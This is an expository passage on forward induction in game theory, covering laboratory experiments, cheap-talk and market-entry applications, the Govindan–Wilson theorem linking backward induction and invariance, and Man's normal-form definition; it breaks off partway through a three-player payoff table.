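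In their appendix, they apply three rationality-based versions of forward induction, including extensive-form rationalizability, to a game with one message per player. These versions keep any strategy that could be sensible under some reasonable belief. All three remove only one of each player's eight strategies, which is to pay for the message and then play safe regardless. A player could still reasonably send a message meaning "I will take the risk if you send one too" and play safe if no reply comes. But if the players expect silence, the sender does not expect a reply. The Govindan–Wilson test starts from an equilibrium outcome, so it has more grounds for ruling out strategies.

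The experiment involved 250 people in groups of ten. Each person played 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners from their group, under one of five conditions.

| Condition | Players who sent "2" | Players who chose the risky action | Risky choices when neither player sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free messages | 89% | 87% | too few cases |
| Messages cost 10 | 24% | 83% | 76% |
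| Messages cost 100 | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| Messages cost 300 | 5% | 28% | 23% |

Players sent far fewer messages when each cost 10 or 100 than when they were free, but cooperation was almost as common. The appeal of the efficient outcome alone does not explain this, because players mostly played safe when messages were unavailable or cost 300. They also did not learn to do without messages over time. In first-round pairs where neither player sent a message, the risky action was about 23 percentage points more common when messages cost 10 or 100 than when they were unavailable.

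The results varied between groups. In one of the seven groups with messages at 100, players chose the risky action only 35 percent of the time, while in one of the three groups without messages they chose it 85 percent of the time.

Blume and colleagues consider the opposite reading of silence, that a player who doesn't pay for a message is not committed to cooperating. This seems at least as natural as the forward induction argument, but it does not fit the data. When messages cost 100, players who chose the risky action after mutual silence earned 891 on average, compared with 800 for playing safe. When messages cost 300, the risky action earned only 391. Blume and colleagues also report that neither level-k reasoning nor quantal response equilibrium, two standard models of limited rationality, predicts efficient play without messages.

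The experiment supports the idea that people interpret a forgone move in light of what it could have achieved, but it does not favor the Govindan–Wilson definition over others. Kohlberg and Mertens's older requirement, that a solution survive the deletion of strategies that are never best replies to it, leads to the same prediction, as does a theory based on sets of strategies that contain all their own best replies. Blume and colleagues doubt that the result extends to larger groups. In a related experiment with nine players, they found that infrequent use of costly messages harmed coordination more.

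### Salience, losses and attitudes to risk

Earlier experiments used simpler games, and their results are mixed. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had people play a version of the outside option game. The option changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction. Cooper and colleagues attributed part of the effect to asymmetry between the players. Giving the option to only one player singles her out, and both players may settle on her favorite match for that reason alone.

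An outside option too small to matter can separate forward induction from salience. Suppose that staying out pays player 1 only 0.5 in the outside option game. She can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 3/4 by going in, so player 2 learns nothing when she turns down 0.5, and the test rules out none of the three equilibria of the battle of the sexes. If play still shifts toward her favorite match, salience is the better explanation.

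In other work that Blume and colleagues review, Cooper and the same co-authors found that players usually reached the efficient outcome of a stag hunt after one of them had turned down an attractive outside option. In another study of the battle of the sexes, players benefited from having an outside option but often took it when forward induction implied that they should not. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt found in 1995 that forward induction predicted behavior only in simple games, where deleting dominated strategies gives the same prediction.

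Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested money burning in 2005 and found that play favored the player who could burn when they presented the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they presented it as a table. Players burned only about 6 percent of the time, which is what the theory predicts but also what we would expect if they ignored the option. In another version, the first mover chose between two identical games, so the choice could not signal anything. Play still favored the first mover, so moving first seems to have been enough to draw attention to that player's preferred match.

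Loss avoidance is another explanation, at least where people pay to play. In 1993, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil auctioned the right to play a coordination game and found that the winners coordinated on better outcomes. Forward induction explains this well, since nobody should bid more than they expect to win. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer then made the fee compulsory, so that paying it revealed nothing about the players' expectations, yet coordination still improved. They concluded that players expect one another to avoid strategies that are sure to lose money. Both explanations predict better coordination when the fee is voluntary, so the auction results alone are not enough to distinguish them.

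Players may also understand the signal but doubt that others will. In a 2016 study, Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini asked participants to explain their reasoning in a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many first movers saw that entering the game could signal their intentions, but were not confident that their partners would see it too. Such a player might sensibly take the outside option, which would help explain why people in experiments often take it more than the theory predicts. It also suggests that the number of people who enter understates how many can follow the argument.

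Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, used games with no hidden moves. Fifty students played against a computer that they knew always chose a best reply to some plan it attributed to them. In the game closest to the theory, the computer could take a payoff of 3 immediately. If it did not, the student could stop the game or let it continue. If the game continued, the computer could take 2 or gamble on getting 4, which it would receive only if the student made a mistake at the end.

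A student who reasons by forward induction should let the game continue. The computer gave up 3, and a player who does that must be aiming for 4 rather than 2. In a second game, the computer gave up 2 and could later take 3, so its first move did not suggest that it would gamble. Forty-two of the 50 students let the first game continue at least as often as the second, which looks like forward induction.

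Ghosh and colleagues also used a shortened version of the first game that began with the student's move. The computer had given up nothing, so the student had no past move to explain and should have stopped at once. Only six students continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one, while 24 did the opposite. The students therefore seem to have looked only at the choice the computer still faced. Many may have thought the computer more likely to gamble when its safe payoff was 2 than when it was 3, and some described this comparison in their written explanations. Without the shortened game, the same behavior would have looked like evidence for forward induction. The study tested extensive-form rationalizability rather than the Govindan–Wilson definition, but both require players to take the forgone payoff into account.

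### Choosing a bias before cheap talk

Economists have used forward induction to choose among equilibria in models of advice. In a cheap talk game, an informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. The two want somewhat different actions, and the size of the difference is called the bias. Such games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the advice, and often have more informative equilibria. Applied work usually assumes the most informative one. Because the advice itself does not affect payoffs, the usual criteria for unused messages do not help justify that choice.

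In *Equilibrium Selection Through Forward Induction in Cheap Talk Games*, Antíc and Persico (2022) add a stage before the cheap talk in which each player chooses a preference parameter at some cost. The gap between the two parameters is the bias. Both choices are public before the sender learns the state of the world and gives advice.

In the standard example, the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal. With a bias of 0.1, there are two equilibria. In one, the sender's message carries no information. In the other, she truthfully reports which of two intervals contains the state, which reduces the receiver's expected loss from about 0.083 to 0.031. The sender also prefers the second equilibrium before she learns the state.

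Suppose the players expect to babble after their chosen parameters, which gives one of them, say the sender, a net payoff of 3. The best equilibrium at those parameters is informative and would give her 6. She can't signal her preference for it by making the expected choice, so she changes her parameter. As she moves it in one direction, her net payoff from the best equilibrium falls from 6 to 3. She stops just before it reaches 3, where the best equilibrium gives her slightly more than 3 and every other equilibrium gives her less. The receiver can then see that her choice makes sense only if she expects the best equilibrium. She gains by deviating, so the players cannot both expect to babble.

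Antíc and Persico show that if the players always coordinate on an equilibrium that is best for both, the outcome is consistent with forward induction. If they do not, the equilibrium still exists under some cost function arbitrarily close to the original, but it fails forward induction. Ordinary cheap talk, in which the biases are fixed, is the limit of games where choosing any other values becomes ever more costly.

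The mechanism resembles money burning, but the costly choice also changes the game that follows, and the persuasive deviation can save money rather than waste it. The argument requires an equilibrium that both players prefer before the sender learns the state. Standard conditions guarantee one, but some cheap talk games don't satisfy them.

Antíc and Persico do not use the Govindan–Wilson definition but a criterion in the spirit of van Damme's 1989 proposal, which rejects an outcome if a player has a deviation after which exactly one continuation equilibrium makes her better off and all the others make her worse off. This criterion compares whole equilibria of the later game, whereas Govindan and Wilson restrict beliefs about individual strategies. The parameters also come from a continuum, and the Govindan–Wilson definition is for finite games.

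*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* studies the same selection problem when the sender can burn money as well as give advice. It finds that the D1 criterion is relatively ineffective in this setting, but that a stronger version selects the most informative equilibrium as the amount she can burn shrinks to zero.

### Entry into a market with recoverable costs

Industrial economists long argued that an established firm can keep rivals out by building more capacity than it needs. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey challenged this in 1996 with a forward induction argument. Their model depends on the order of moves and on whether a firm can recover part of what it paid for capacity if it leaves the market.

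An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how much a firm recovers when it leaves. An incumbent already has capacity. An entrant can stay out and get 0, or build capacity at a cost of 6. Both firms then decide at the same time whether to stay or leave. A firm earns 10 if it stays alone and 1 if both stay, and it recovers 4 if it leaves.

Suppose everyone expects the entrant to stay out because the incumbent would fight for the market. If the entrant builds and then leaves, it loses 2, so that strategy is irrelevant. If it builds and stays, it breaks even when the incumbent leaves with probability 5/9, so that strategy is relevant. An incumbent that sees the entrant build must therefore be certain that the entrant will stay. The incumbent would get 1 by staying too and 4 by leaving, so it leaves. The entrant then makes 4 by building, so the outcome in which it stays out fails the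 test.

If the incumbent could recover nothing by leaving, it would stay for a payoff of 1 rather than leave for 0, and the entrant would stay out. The traditional argument for excess capacity relies on this case. When costs are partly recoverable, the firm that commits its money last has the advantage, much as the last player to burn money does in a battle of the sexes.

The test gives the right answer in this example but is not needed. Building and then leaving is worse than staying out whatever the incumbent does, so deleting dominated strategies gives the same result. Bagwell and Ramey's argument, which predates the Govindan–Wilson definition, can also rest on iterated deletion.

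Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003) tested a game inspired by Bagwell and Ramey's model in the laboratory. The incumbent tended to keep the market, contrary to the forward induction prediction. Players seemed to think the first mover had an advantage even if it had not committed itself by building capacity, and experience did not change their minds. Brandts and colleagues found strong evidence that forward induction influenced most participants, but its influence was too weak to overturn the first mover's advantage.

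## The theorem that backward induction and invariance imply forward induction

Forward induction has so far been an extra assumption about how a player explains an unexpected move. Someone who treats In as a mistake can consistently reject that assumption. Govindan and Wilson's main theorem makes forward induction harder to reject by deriving it from backward induction and invariance, neither of which refers to how players explain moves. Invariance requires that a solution not change when someone adds redundant strategies to a game or redraws its tree in a way that keeps the reduced normal form.

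### What the theorem states

Govindan and Wilson's theorem covers two-player games in which payoffs are generic and the players have perfect recall. Take an outcome of such a game, and suppose that every game with the same reduced normal form has a sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. They proved that the original outcome then satisfies forward induction. Outcomes of two games with the same reduced normal form are equivalent if they match once we replace each redundant strategy with the mixture it duplicates.

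There are infinitely many such games, because there is no limit to the lotteries one can add, so nobody could check the condition for each one. The theorem's contrapositive is easier to use. If an outcome fails the test, at least one of these games has no sequential equilibrium that leads to that outcome, and in small examples we can find such a game.

Govindan and Wilson do not claim the converse, that every outcome passing the test has a sequential equilibrium in every redrawn game. Man shows that, under her version of the definition, an equilibrium can satisfy forward induction without satisfying backward induction. She also shows that every game with generic payoffs has at least one outcome that meets the theorem's condition of having a sequential equilibrium in every redrawn game.

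The theorem already appears in Govindan and Wilson (2008), *Decision-Theoretic Forward Induction*. The title reflects their view that they had derived forward induction from decision theory, which studies how one person should choose under uncertainty. Backward induction requires each choice to be the best one given the player's beliefs at that point. Invariance requires that a player not be swayed by how the choice is described. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, compare invariance to the absence of framing effects. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "framing effects" for different reactions to the same information presented differently. Both principles apply to a single person facing uncertainty, and neither requires player 2 to guess what player 1 was trying to do.

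### Adding a lottery to the outside option game

In the usual tree for this game, Out is a sequential equilibrium outcome. Suppose that after In, player 1 has a third choice, X, besides T and B. X is a lottery that gives the Out payoffs with probability 3/4 and otherwise plays T for her. Player 2 moves only if the game has not ended, and he cannot tell whether she chose T, chose B, or chose X and drew T.

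| Player 1's choice after In | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| B | (0,0) | (1,3) |
| X | (2.25,1.75) | (1.5,1.5) |

X duplicates a mixture of Out and T, so adding it does not change the reduced normal form. But X gives player 1 a higher payoff than B against both L and R, so no equilibrium of the subgame uses B. Player 2 does better with L against both T and X, and player 1 does better with T than with X against L, so the only equilibrium of the subgame is (T,L). It gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and she enters the subgame in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game. No sequential equilibrium of this tree has the outcome Out, so Out does not meet the theorem's condition.

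This argument does not require anyone to interpret a surprising move. The lottery X brings most of the outside option back into the subgame. In the original tree, a player 1 who has gone in and expects R can do no better than B, because Out is no longer available. The forward induction argument against B compares it with Out, and that comparison arises at her second choice only once X is added.

The lottery can put any probability strictly between 1/2 and 1 on Out, since it must beat B and include some chance of T. If the probability is 1/2, the lottery gives the same payoff as B against R, so (B,R) remains an equilibrium of the subgame and Out survives. A copy of Out also beats B, but then player 2 moves only if player 1 deviates, and he can still attribute the deviation to player 1 choosing B by mistake.

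Hillas and Kohlberg introduced the device, with the same odds, in their own version of the game. They did not find the result very surprising in this case, since deleting weakly dominated strategies twice leads to the same outcome.

### Redrawing the tree without a lottery

Sometimes regrouping a player's moves is enough to eliminate an equilibrium outcome. In Reny's game from the discussion of the test, player 1 chooses among Out, T and B in a single move, and Out is a sequential equilibrium outcome because player 2 may think she chose T. If she instead decides first between Out and In, and then between T and B, the subgame after In has one equilibrium, in which both players mix with equal odds and she gets 3. She therefore chooses In, since Out gives her only 2.

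*Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) uses an example of Hillas's in which the regrouping is less obvious. Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and can stop, which gives (4,0), or continue. If she continues, player 2 picks a, b or c without seeing the coin.

| Player 1 continues after | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | (2,6) | (6,4) | (2,0) |
| Tails | (6,0) | (6,4) | (0,6) |

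In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 always stops because player 2 would take continuing as a sign of tails and pick c. In a second version of the game, she chooses before the toss. She first decides whether to stop on both heads and tails and, if not, picks one of her three other plans. The subgame in which she picks among those three has only one equilibrium, where she always continues and player 2 picks b. That equilibrium gives her 6, so always stopping is no longer a subgame-perfect outcome.

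The forward induction test rejects the same outcome. If player 2 would mix b and c equally, player 1 gets 4 by continuing after heads, the same as by stopping, but only 3 by continuing after tails. To deter her after heads and leave her indifferent after tails, player 2 would have to mix a and c. He has no reason to do that, because b gives him a higher payoff whenever a and c are equally good for him. Player 2 must therefore attribute an unexpected continuation to heads and pick a, and then player 1 gains by continuing after tails.

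### Why the lottery confines beliefs to relevant strategies

For short games, the lottery leads to a general argument. Suppose that player 1 either takes a sure payoff or chooses one of several ways to go in, and that player 2 then moves once without seeing which way she chose. Suppose also that the outcome Out has a sequential equilibrium however we redraw the tree, and that at least one way of going in is relevant. (If none is, the test does not restrict player 2's belief.)

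An irrelevant way of going in gives player 1 less than Out against every reply by player 2 that occurs in an equilibrium with the outcome Out, so there is a smallest loss, c. A relevant way may also give her less than Out against some of these replies, but the loss is never more than some amount M. In a redrawn tree, she first gives up Out and then chooses how to go in, with a lottery added to the second choice. The lottery plays the relevant strategy with a small probability ε and otherwise gives her the payoff from Out. Her loss from the lottery is at most εM, which is less than c if ε is small enough.

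In the redrawn tree, an irrelevant strategy is therefore never optimal at her second choice, as long as player 2's reply keeps her out. By assumption, this tree has a sequential equilibrium with the outcome Out. In that equilibrium, player 2 expects that after giving up Out she would play only relevant strategies, chosen directly or through the lottery. Consistency ties his belief on seeing In to that expectation. His belief is therefore confined to relevant strategies and his reply still keeps her out, as the test requires.

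In the outside option game, c is 1, because B gives 1 instead of 2 against R, and M is 2, because T gives 0 against R. The lottery works if ε is below 1/2, which agrees with the range found above.

The same construction rules out the outcome of the beer–quiche game in which both types eat quiche. Suppose the sender picks a complete plan before learning her type. She first decides whether to eat quiche whatever her type and, if not, chooses among her other plans. We add a lottery that follows "strong drinks beer, weak eats quiche" with probability 1/4 and "both eat quiche" otherwise. The receiver must fight beer drinkers at least half the time to support the quiche outcome. The table gives the sender's average payoff at the two ends of that range.

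| Sender's plan | Receiver fights half of beer drinkers | Receiver fights all beer drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Both eat quiche | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Strong drinks beer, weak eats quiche | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Strong eats quiche, weak drinks beer | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Both drink beer | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Lottery | 2.1 | 1.875 |

Without the lottery, a sender who has given up the quiche plan and expects a fight does best with the third plan, so the receiver can keep believing that beer drinkers are weak. With the lottery available, she would never choose that plan. Any beer then comes from a strong sender, so the receiver does not fight and the second plan pays her 3. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Hillas tried the method on other examples in 1994, including some that Cho and Kreps had devised to show that certain definitions of forward induction were too strong. Backward induction and invariance gave the strong answer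 in those examples too.

The 2009 theorem also covers longer trees, in which both players may have departed from their plans and the predicted outcome need not be a sure payoff. It is restricted to two players because a player's expected payoff against one opponent is linear in that opponent's probabilities. If player 1 stays out against each of two replies by player 2, she therefore also stays out against any mixture of them. This fails with two opponents. Suppose player 1 has a sure payoff of 0.5, and going in gives her 3 if both opponents pick L and 0 otherwise. She stays out if only one of them picks L, whichever one it is. But if each independently picks L half the time, going in gives her an average of 0.75. In their 2007 working paper, Govindan and Wilson give such nonlinearities as the reason games with more players need stronger premises.

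Generic payoffs matter because exact ties can let a sequential equilibrium use a weakly dominated strategy. Govindan and Wilson's 2006 paper gives an example of van Damme's in which player 1 can choose between (1,1) and (0,0) herself or leave the same choice to player 2. Leaving it to him is sequentially rational, because she expects him to choose (1,1), but it is weakly dominated, because she gains nothing by it and he might choose (0,0) by mistake. A small change to either of the (1,1) payoffs would break the tie. Generic payoffs also guarantee that all the equilibria in one connected set share an outcome, which makes it reasonable to accept or reject outcomes rather than individual equilibria.

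### From the conjecture to the published theorem

The idea behind the theorem comes from Hillas and Kohlberg, who noticed in 1996 how similar the two kinds of induction are. In backward induction, players trust the others' later choices to be rational, and in forward induction their earlier ones. Invariance treats a past choice that a player has not seen the same as a future one, so the two principles should be connected. Hillas and Kohlberg found that backward induction with invariance gave the results of forward induction in every example they had examined, but cautioned that they had seen this only in examples.

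Govindan and Wilson circulated several versions of a proof between 2006 and 2009, and their definition of forward induction changed over that time. The 2007 version follows the conjecture closely. In that version, a strategy is an inferior reply if it is not optimal in any equilibrium with the predicted outcome, and an outcome satisfies forward induction if it survives the deletion of all such strategies. The later versions keep these strategies in the game and restrict what players may believe about them.

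| Version | Form of backward induction | Form of forward induction | Games covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, on outcomes | quasi-perfect equilibrium | the outcome survives deletion of inferior replies | two players, perfect recall |
| 2007, on sets of equilibria | proper equilibrium | the set contains a proper equilibrium of the game left after deletion | two players; any number with stronger premises |
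| 2008 and 2009 | sequential equilibrium | beliefs confined to relevant strategies | two players, perfect recall, generic payoffs |

A quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme defined in 1984, is a sequential equilibrium in which no player's continuation from any information set is weakly dominated. Each player allows for small trembles by the others but not by himself. In van Damme's example, quasi-perfection rules out leaving the choice to player 2. Pimienta and Shen point out that quasi-perfect equilibrium and Selten's perfect equilibrium can select entirely different strategies in the same game, and that Mertens considered quasi-perfect equilibrium superior because it always excludes weakly dominated strategies. According to Govindan and Wilson's 2025 paper, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide when payoffs are generic. The 2009 theorem can therefore be stated in terms of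 sequential equilibrium, the more familiar concept.

A proper equilibrium, a concept due to Roger Myerson, is the limit of trembles in which worse mistakes are always far less likely than milder ones. It leads to a sequential equilibrium in every tree with the same normal form, but adding a redundant strategy can upset it. In the outside option game, Out supported by R is proper because player 1 loses more against R by playing T than by playing B, so player 2 can expect B. When the table includes the lottery X, B is a worse mistake than X, so player 2 must consider X far more likely than B. X gives him a move only when it has drawn T, so he prefers L. The 2007 theorem therefore requires a proper equilibrium in every game with the same *reduced* normal form.

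The published theorem is narrower than the working paper's because it does not cover games with ties or games with more than two players. But it defines forward induction as a condition on beliefs in the game as given, which makes the five-step test possible. The 2025 paper returns to quasi-perfect equilibrium and extends the program to any number of players, with a further axiom that adding irrelevant players should not matter.

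### Is an added lottery harmless?

Since the theorem is a valid deduction, a critic who wants to keep Out has to reject a premise, and the natural one to reject is the one that allows the added lottery. The argument for allowing it is that player 1 could already randomize on her own. She can toss coins before the game, take Out with probability 3/4, and otherwise go in and play T. Player 2 learns only whether he has a move, and every payoff is the same as with X. Hillas and Kohlberg find it hard to say what preventing a player from randomizing would mean.

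A critic can object to the timing in the redrawn tree, where player 1 gives up the outside option and then enters a lottery that may return it. Real commitments often don't allow this. A firm that has sunk its money into a factory cannot enter a lottery to get it back. Defenders can reply that X, as a complete plan, doesn't require this, because player 1 could draw the lot before giving anything up. That reply is convincing if we are comparing plans, but less so for someone who thinks of In as a slip. After an actual slip, player 1 can choose only T or B, as in the original tree, and she picks B if she expects R. The critic may therefore accept backward induction in the original tree but deny that the redrawn tree describes the real situation.

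Hillas and Kohlberg answer concerns of this sort by saying that if mistakes are possible, the game should include them as moves by Nature with stated probabilities. In the outside option game, suppose again that each of player 1's choices goes wrong one time in a hundred, that she plans Out followed by B, and that player 2 plans R. He gets to move in one game out of a hundred and is then 99 percent sure that she has played B, so R pays him 2.97 on average and L only 0.01. She gets 1.99 on average, and would get about 1 if she tried to go in. Each player's plan is strictly better than the alternatives, and player 2 always has some chance of having to move, so adding lotteries or regrouping moves cannot upset this equilibrium.

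Forward induction therefore gives no reason to reject an outcome close to Out when slips are part of the game, however rare they are. The theorem applies to games in which mistakes have zero probability, and some theorists doubt that this is the right starting point. Hillas and Kohlberg quote Robert Aumann's view that "True rationality requires 'noise'", and note that John Harsanyi and Selten attached error probabilities to every move. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree because a theory without built-in mistakes is more general, since one can always apply it to a game that lists the mistakes explicitly. That seems right as a matter of method, but the theorem cannot settle the hard factual question of whether a surprising move in a particular market or dispute is more likely to be a slip or a plan.

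### Should a solution ignore how a game is drawn?

Man gives the most direct defense of invariance. Game theorists have shown that any two finite trees with perfect recall and the same reduced normal form can be turned into one another through a few kinds of changes, including swapping the order of simultaneous moves, merging a player's successive moves, adding a move that makes no difference, replacing a lottery with its expected payoffs, and adding a mixed strategy as a pure one. She argues that anyone who thinks forward induction should depend on the tree has to say which of these changes matters. A critic who takes slips literally can answer that merging moves and adding mixtures both change what can follow a slip.

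Hillas and Kohlberg defend invariance as a claim about which behavior is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody who expects it has a reason to depart from it. This depends only on each player's best replies to what the others might do, so if two games have the same best replies, the same behavior is self-enforcing in both. They do not claim that people will play the two games in the same way. Huck and Müller found that presentation did matter when one player could burn money. That result does not count against invariance as Hillas and Kohlberg interpret it, but it does count against using the theorem to predict what people will do, and many economists use forward induction to make such predictions.

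Sequential equilibrium depends on the tree, as Reny's game shows, and Govindan and Wilson regard this as its main deficiency. Combining it with invariance is complicated because a game may have no single equilibrium that remains sequential in every equivalent tree. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate this with a game from Kohlberg and Mertens. Player 1 can take (1,−1) or play a matching game for stakes of 2, which she wins if the players choose M and L or B and R. In the redrawn game, she can also choose a lottery that gives the sure payoff with probability α and otherwise plays M. The redrawn game has only one sequential equilibrium, in which player 2 picks L with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α). That is 5/12 if α is 1/2 and 1/3 if α is 0.8. Player 1 takes the sure payoff in all of these games, but player 2's plan depends on a lottery that player 1 never uses.

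Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that a solution should not have to be a single equilibrium, rather than that backward induction and invariance are incompatible. Player 1 only needs to know that the matching game is worth less to her than 1, so she can choose without a precise forecast of player 2's move. Govindan and Wilson's theorem fits that view, since it requires an equivalent outcome in each game but allows behavior off the equilibrium path to vary.

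But even the outcome can change. In a game of Mertens's that Hillas and Kohlberg analyze, two players alternate moves with perfect information. Player 1 can end the game at once with (0,0). If she does not, player 2 can end it with (0,0) or (1,−1), or let it continue to endings that all give player 1 a negative payoff. The only backward-induction solution is for player 1 to end the game immediately, because player 2 would let it continue and she would lose 1. Hillas and Kohlberg then add one lottery for each player and let player 2 decide first whether to end the game. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the new tree, player 2 ends the game and player 1 would have let it continue.

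The game contains ties, so the 2009 theorem does not apply to it. But anyone who accepts backward induction and invariance for all games must accept, as Hillas and Kohlberg do, that this game's solution includes much more than its one subgame-perfect equilibrium. A reader who finds the original backward induction argument compelling in a game with no hidden moves and only four decisions has good reason to doubt invariance.

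## Dependence on how the game tree is drawn, and versions that remove it

The 2009 theorem assumes invariance, but the forward induction test it derives is not invariant. An outcome can fail the test in one tree and pass it in another with the same reduced normal form. Man pointed this out in her working paper and proposed a definition that uses only the reduced normal form. The theorem still holds because its premise covers all the redrawn games, and Out in the outside option game violates that premise whichever tree we start from. But anyone who applies the five-step test directly has to pick a tree, and the result can depend on that choice.

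### A tree in which Out passes

In Man's redrawing of the outside option game, player 1 chooses among Out, T and B in a single move. Player 2 then picks L or R without seeing her choice. He picks even after Out, when his choice has no effect and both players get 2. The payoff table is unchanged.

The relevant strategies for Out are still Out, T, L and R, and the test still restricts player 2's belief, because relevant strategies reach his information set. But Out is now one of those strategies, so he can be certain that player 1 chose it. L and R then both give him 2, so R is a best reply. Against R, player 1 gets 2 from Out, 1 from B and 0 from T, so she stays out and the outcome passes the test.

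The problem comes from the idle move after Out, which puts Out, which player 2 expects, in the same information set as the unexpected moves T and B. The test restricts player 2's belief at that information set, but not the relative likelihood of T and B when the belief gives both of them probability zero. Merging player 1's two choices does not cause the problem, because if player 2 moves only after T or B, he must still be certain of T, and Out fails.

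We can redraw any game in this way by letting each player choose a complete strategy without seeing anything the others do. Play then reaches every information set, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs, and those beliefs include only strategies that players use in the equilibrium, all of which are relevant. Every Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game therefore passes the test in the redrawn one, including outcomes that depend on empty threats. In the stop-or-continue game, player 1 stops and takes (2,5) because player 2 plans to answer "continue" with (0,0) instead of (4,1). If he has to commit to his plan while she is choosing, and is certain that she will stop, the plan doesn't lower his expected payoff, so the outcome passes.

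### Whether player 2 has anything to infer

One could defend the original test by saying that it gives the right answer in both trees. In the redrawn game, Player 2 never observes anything unexpected that he would have to explain, so forward induction should impose no restriction.

Man answers that player 2 does not need to observe a surprise, because he can still reason from the table that his choice matters only if player 1 has chosen T or B, and so prepare for T. She adds that a definition that depends on the tree is hard to use in many applications, because it is unclear whether the people involved have any particular tree in mind. George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had shown in 1993 how to define information sets for a table, so that a player can reason in this way without a tree.

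In the redrawn game, player 2 is like someone who leaves written instructions for an event he does not expect. He would sensibly write them as if the event had happened, and so reason just as he would on seeing In. But he must be cautious enough to allow that he might be wrong about Out, because if he were completely certain of it, he would have no reason to prefer one instruction to another. Man's own definition requires this caution.

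Another reason to care about the tree is its effect on what players learn from experience. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (2022) argues that trees with the same normal form present the same problem to a player who faces fixed and known strategies, but can differ in what players observe and therefore in what they learn about one another. Its learning models support only some of the invariance principles. This is a good objection to using the normal form to predict what people will learn to do, but a weaker one to Man's claim about how player 2 should reason once he and player 1 already expect Out.

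### A definition that uses only the table

Govindan and Wilson outlined a normal-form version of forward induction in an appendix to their 2009 paper, and Man developed it. It uses Selten's idea of trembles. A combination of mixed strategies is an ε-perfect equilibrium if every pure strategy has positive probability and any pure strategy that is not a best reply to the other players' strategies has probability at most ε. A normal form perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Because every pure strategy has positive probability in an ε-perfect equilibrium, a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply there.

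Let σᵢⁿ(s) be the probability that player i gives to pure strategy s at step n of such a sequence. The definition has two parts:

- A strategy is relevant for an outcome if some sequence of ε-perfect equilibria converges to an equilibrium with that outcome, and the strategy is a best reply to the others at every step.
- An outcome satisfies forward induction if it comes from the limit of a sequence in which σᵢⁿ(s′)/σᵢⁿ(s) → 0 for every player i, every relevant strategy s and every irrelevant strategy s′ of that player.

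Relevant strategies thus become infinitely more likely than irrelevant ones, even if both have probability zero in the limit.

In the outside option game, suppose player 1 plays Out with probability 0.96, T with probability 0.03 and B with probability 0.01, while player 2 plays L with probability 2/3. Apart from his payoff when she plays Out, player 2 expects 0.03 × 1 from L and 0.01 × 3 from R, so he is indifferent. Player 1 expects 2 from Out, 2 from T and 1/3 from B. If we shrink the probabilities of T and B but keep their three-to-one ratio, Out, T, L and R remain best replies, so all four are relevant. B is irrelevant because Out always pays player 1 more.

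Forward induction now requires B to be infinitely rarer than T. If, for example, T has probability 1/1,000 and B has probability 1/1,000,000, L adds 0.001 to player 2's expected payoff and R adds 0.000003. He therefore plays L almost always, so T gives player 1 nearly 3 and she no longer stays out. This calculation uses only the table, so Out also fails in the tree with the idle move.

Adding a redundant strategy does not change the result either. A mixture is a best reply only if every pure strategy in it is one, so a lottery between Out and T is relevant for Out, but a lottery with any chance of B is not.

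A table has no endpoints, so this version needs another way to say when two equilibria have the same outcome. In the redrawn tree, "Out, then L" and "Out, then R" are separate endpoints. If we counted them as different outcomes, "Out, then R" would come only from equilibria in which player 2 is certain to play R. T would earn nothing in those equilibria, so it would be irrelevant and the argument against Out would fail. Man treats the two endpoints as the same outcome. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Man constructed outcome spaces for normal form games, so the definition no longer depends on a tree for its outcomes.

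Man considered a looser rule that would count every best reply to the limiting equilibrium as relevant. She rejected it because many poor strategies are best replies when play never reaches the point where they do badly. For example, player 2's plan to choose (0,0) over (4,1) is a best reply to a player 1 who is certain to stop.

The trembles can be thought of as an ordered list of hypotheses. Player 2 is sure of Out, but has a second hypothesis in case he is wrong, a third in case that is wrong too, and so on. Man describes forward induction as the rule that every combination of relevant strategies comes before any combination that includes an irrelevant one on this list. Her formal condition is slightly weaker, because it compares only strategies of the same player.

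The difference can matter with three or more players. Suppose that two players each make a relevant deviation with probability 1/1,000, and that one of them makes an irrelevant deviation with probability 1/100,000. The irrelevant deviation is 100 times rarer than the same player's relevant one, but ten times likelier than both relevant deviations together. A third player who could have been reached either by both relevant deviations or by the irrelevant one alone would then suspect the irrelevant one. Zheng restates the normal-form version for game trees with a condition on whole combinations, which rules this out. The original test also rules it out when the third player's information set is relevant.

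### Repeating the test

The beliefs that pass the test can make further strategies unreasonable. Man shows this with a three-player game. Player 1 can stay out, which gives everyone 2, or go in with T or B. Player 2 then picks L or R without knowing which way she went in, and player 3 picks U, D or W without seeing either choice. (W is Man's M, renamed to avoid a clash with another game.)

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 picks U | Player 3 picks D | Player 3 picks W |
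|---|---|---|---|
| T, L | (3,1,1) | (0,2,0) | (0,0,−1) |
| T, R | (0,0,1) | (0,3,0) | (0,1,−1) |
| B, L | (0,1,0) | (0,2,1) | (0,0,−1) |
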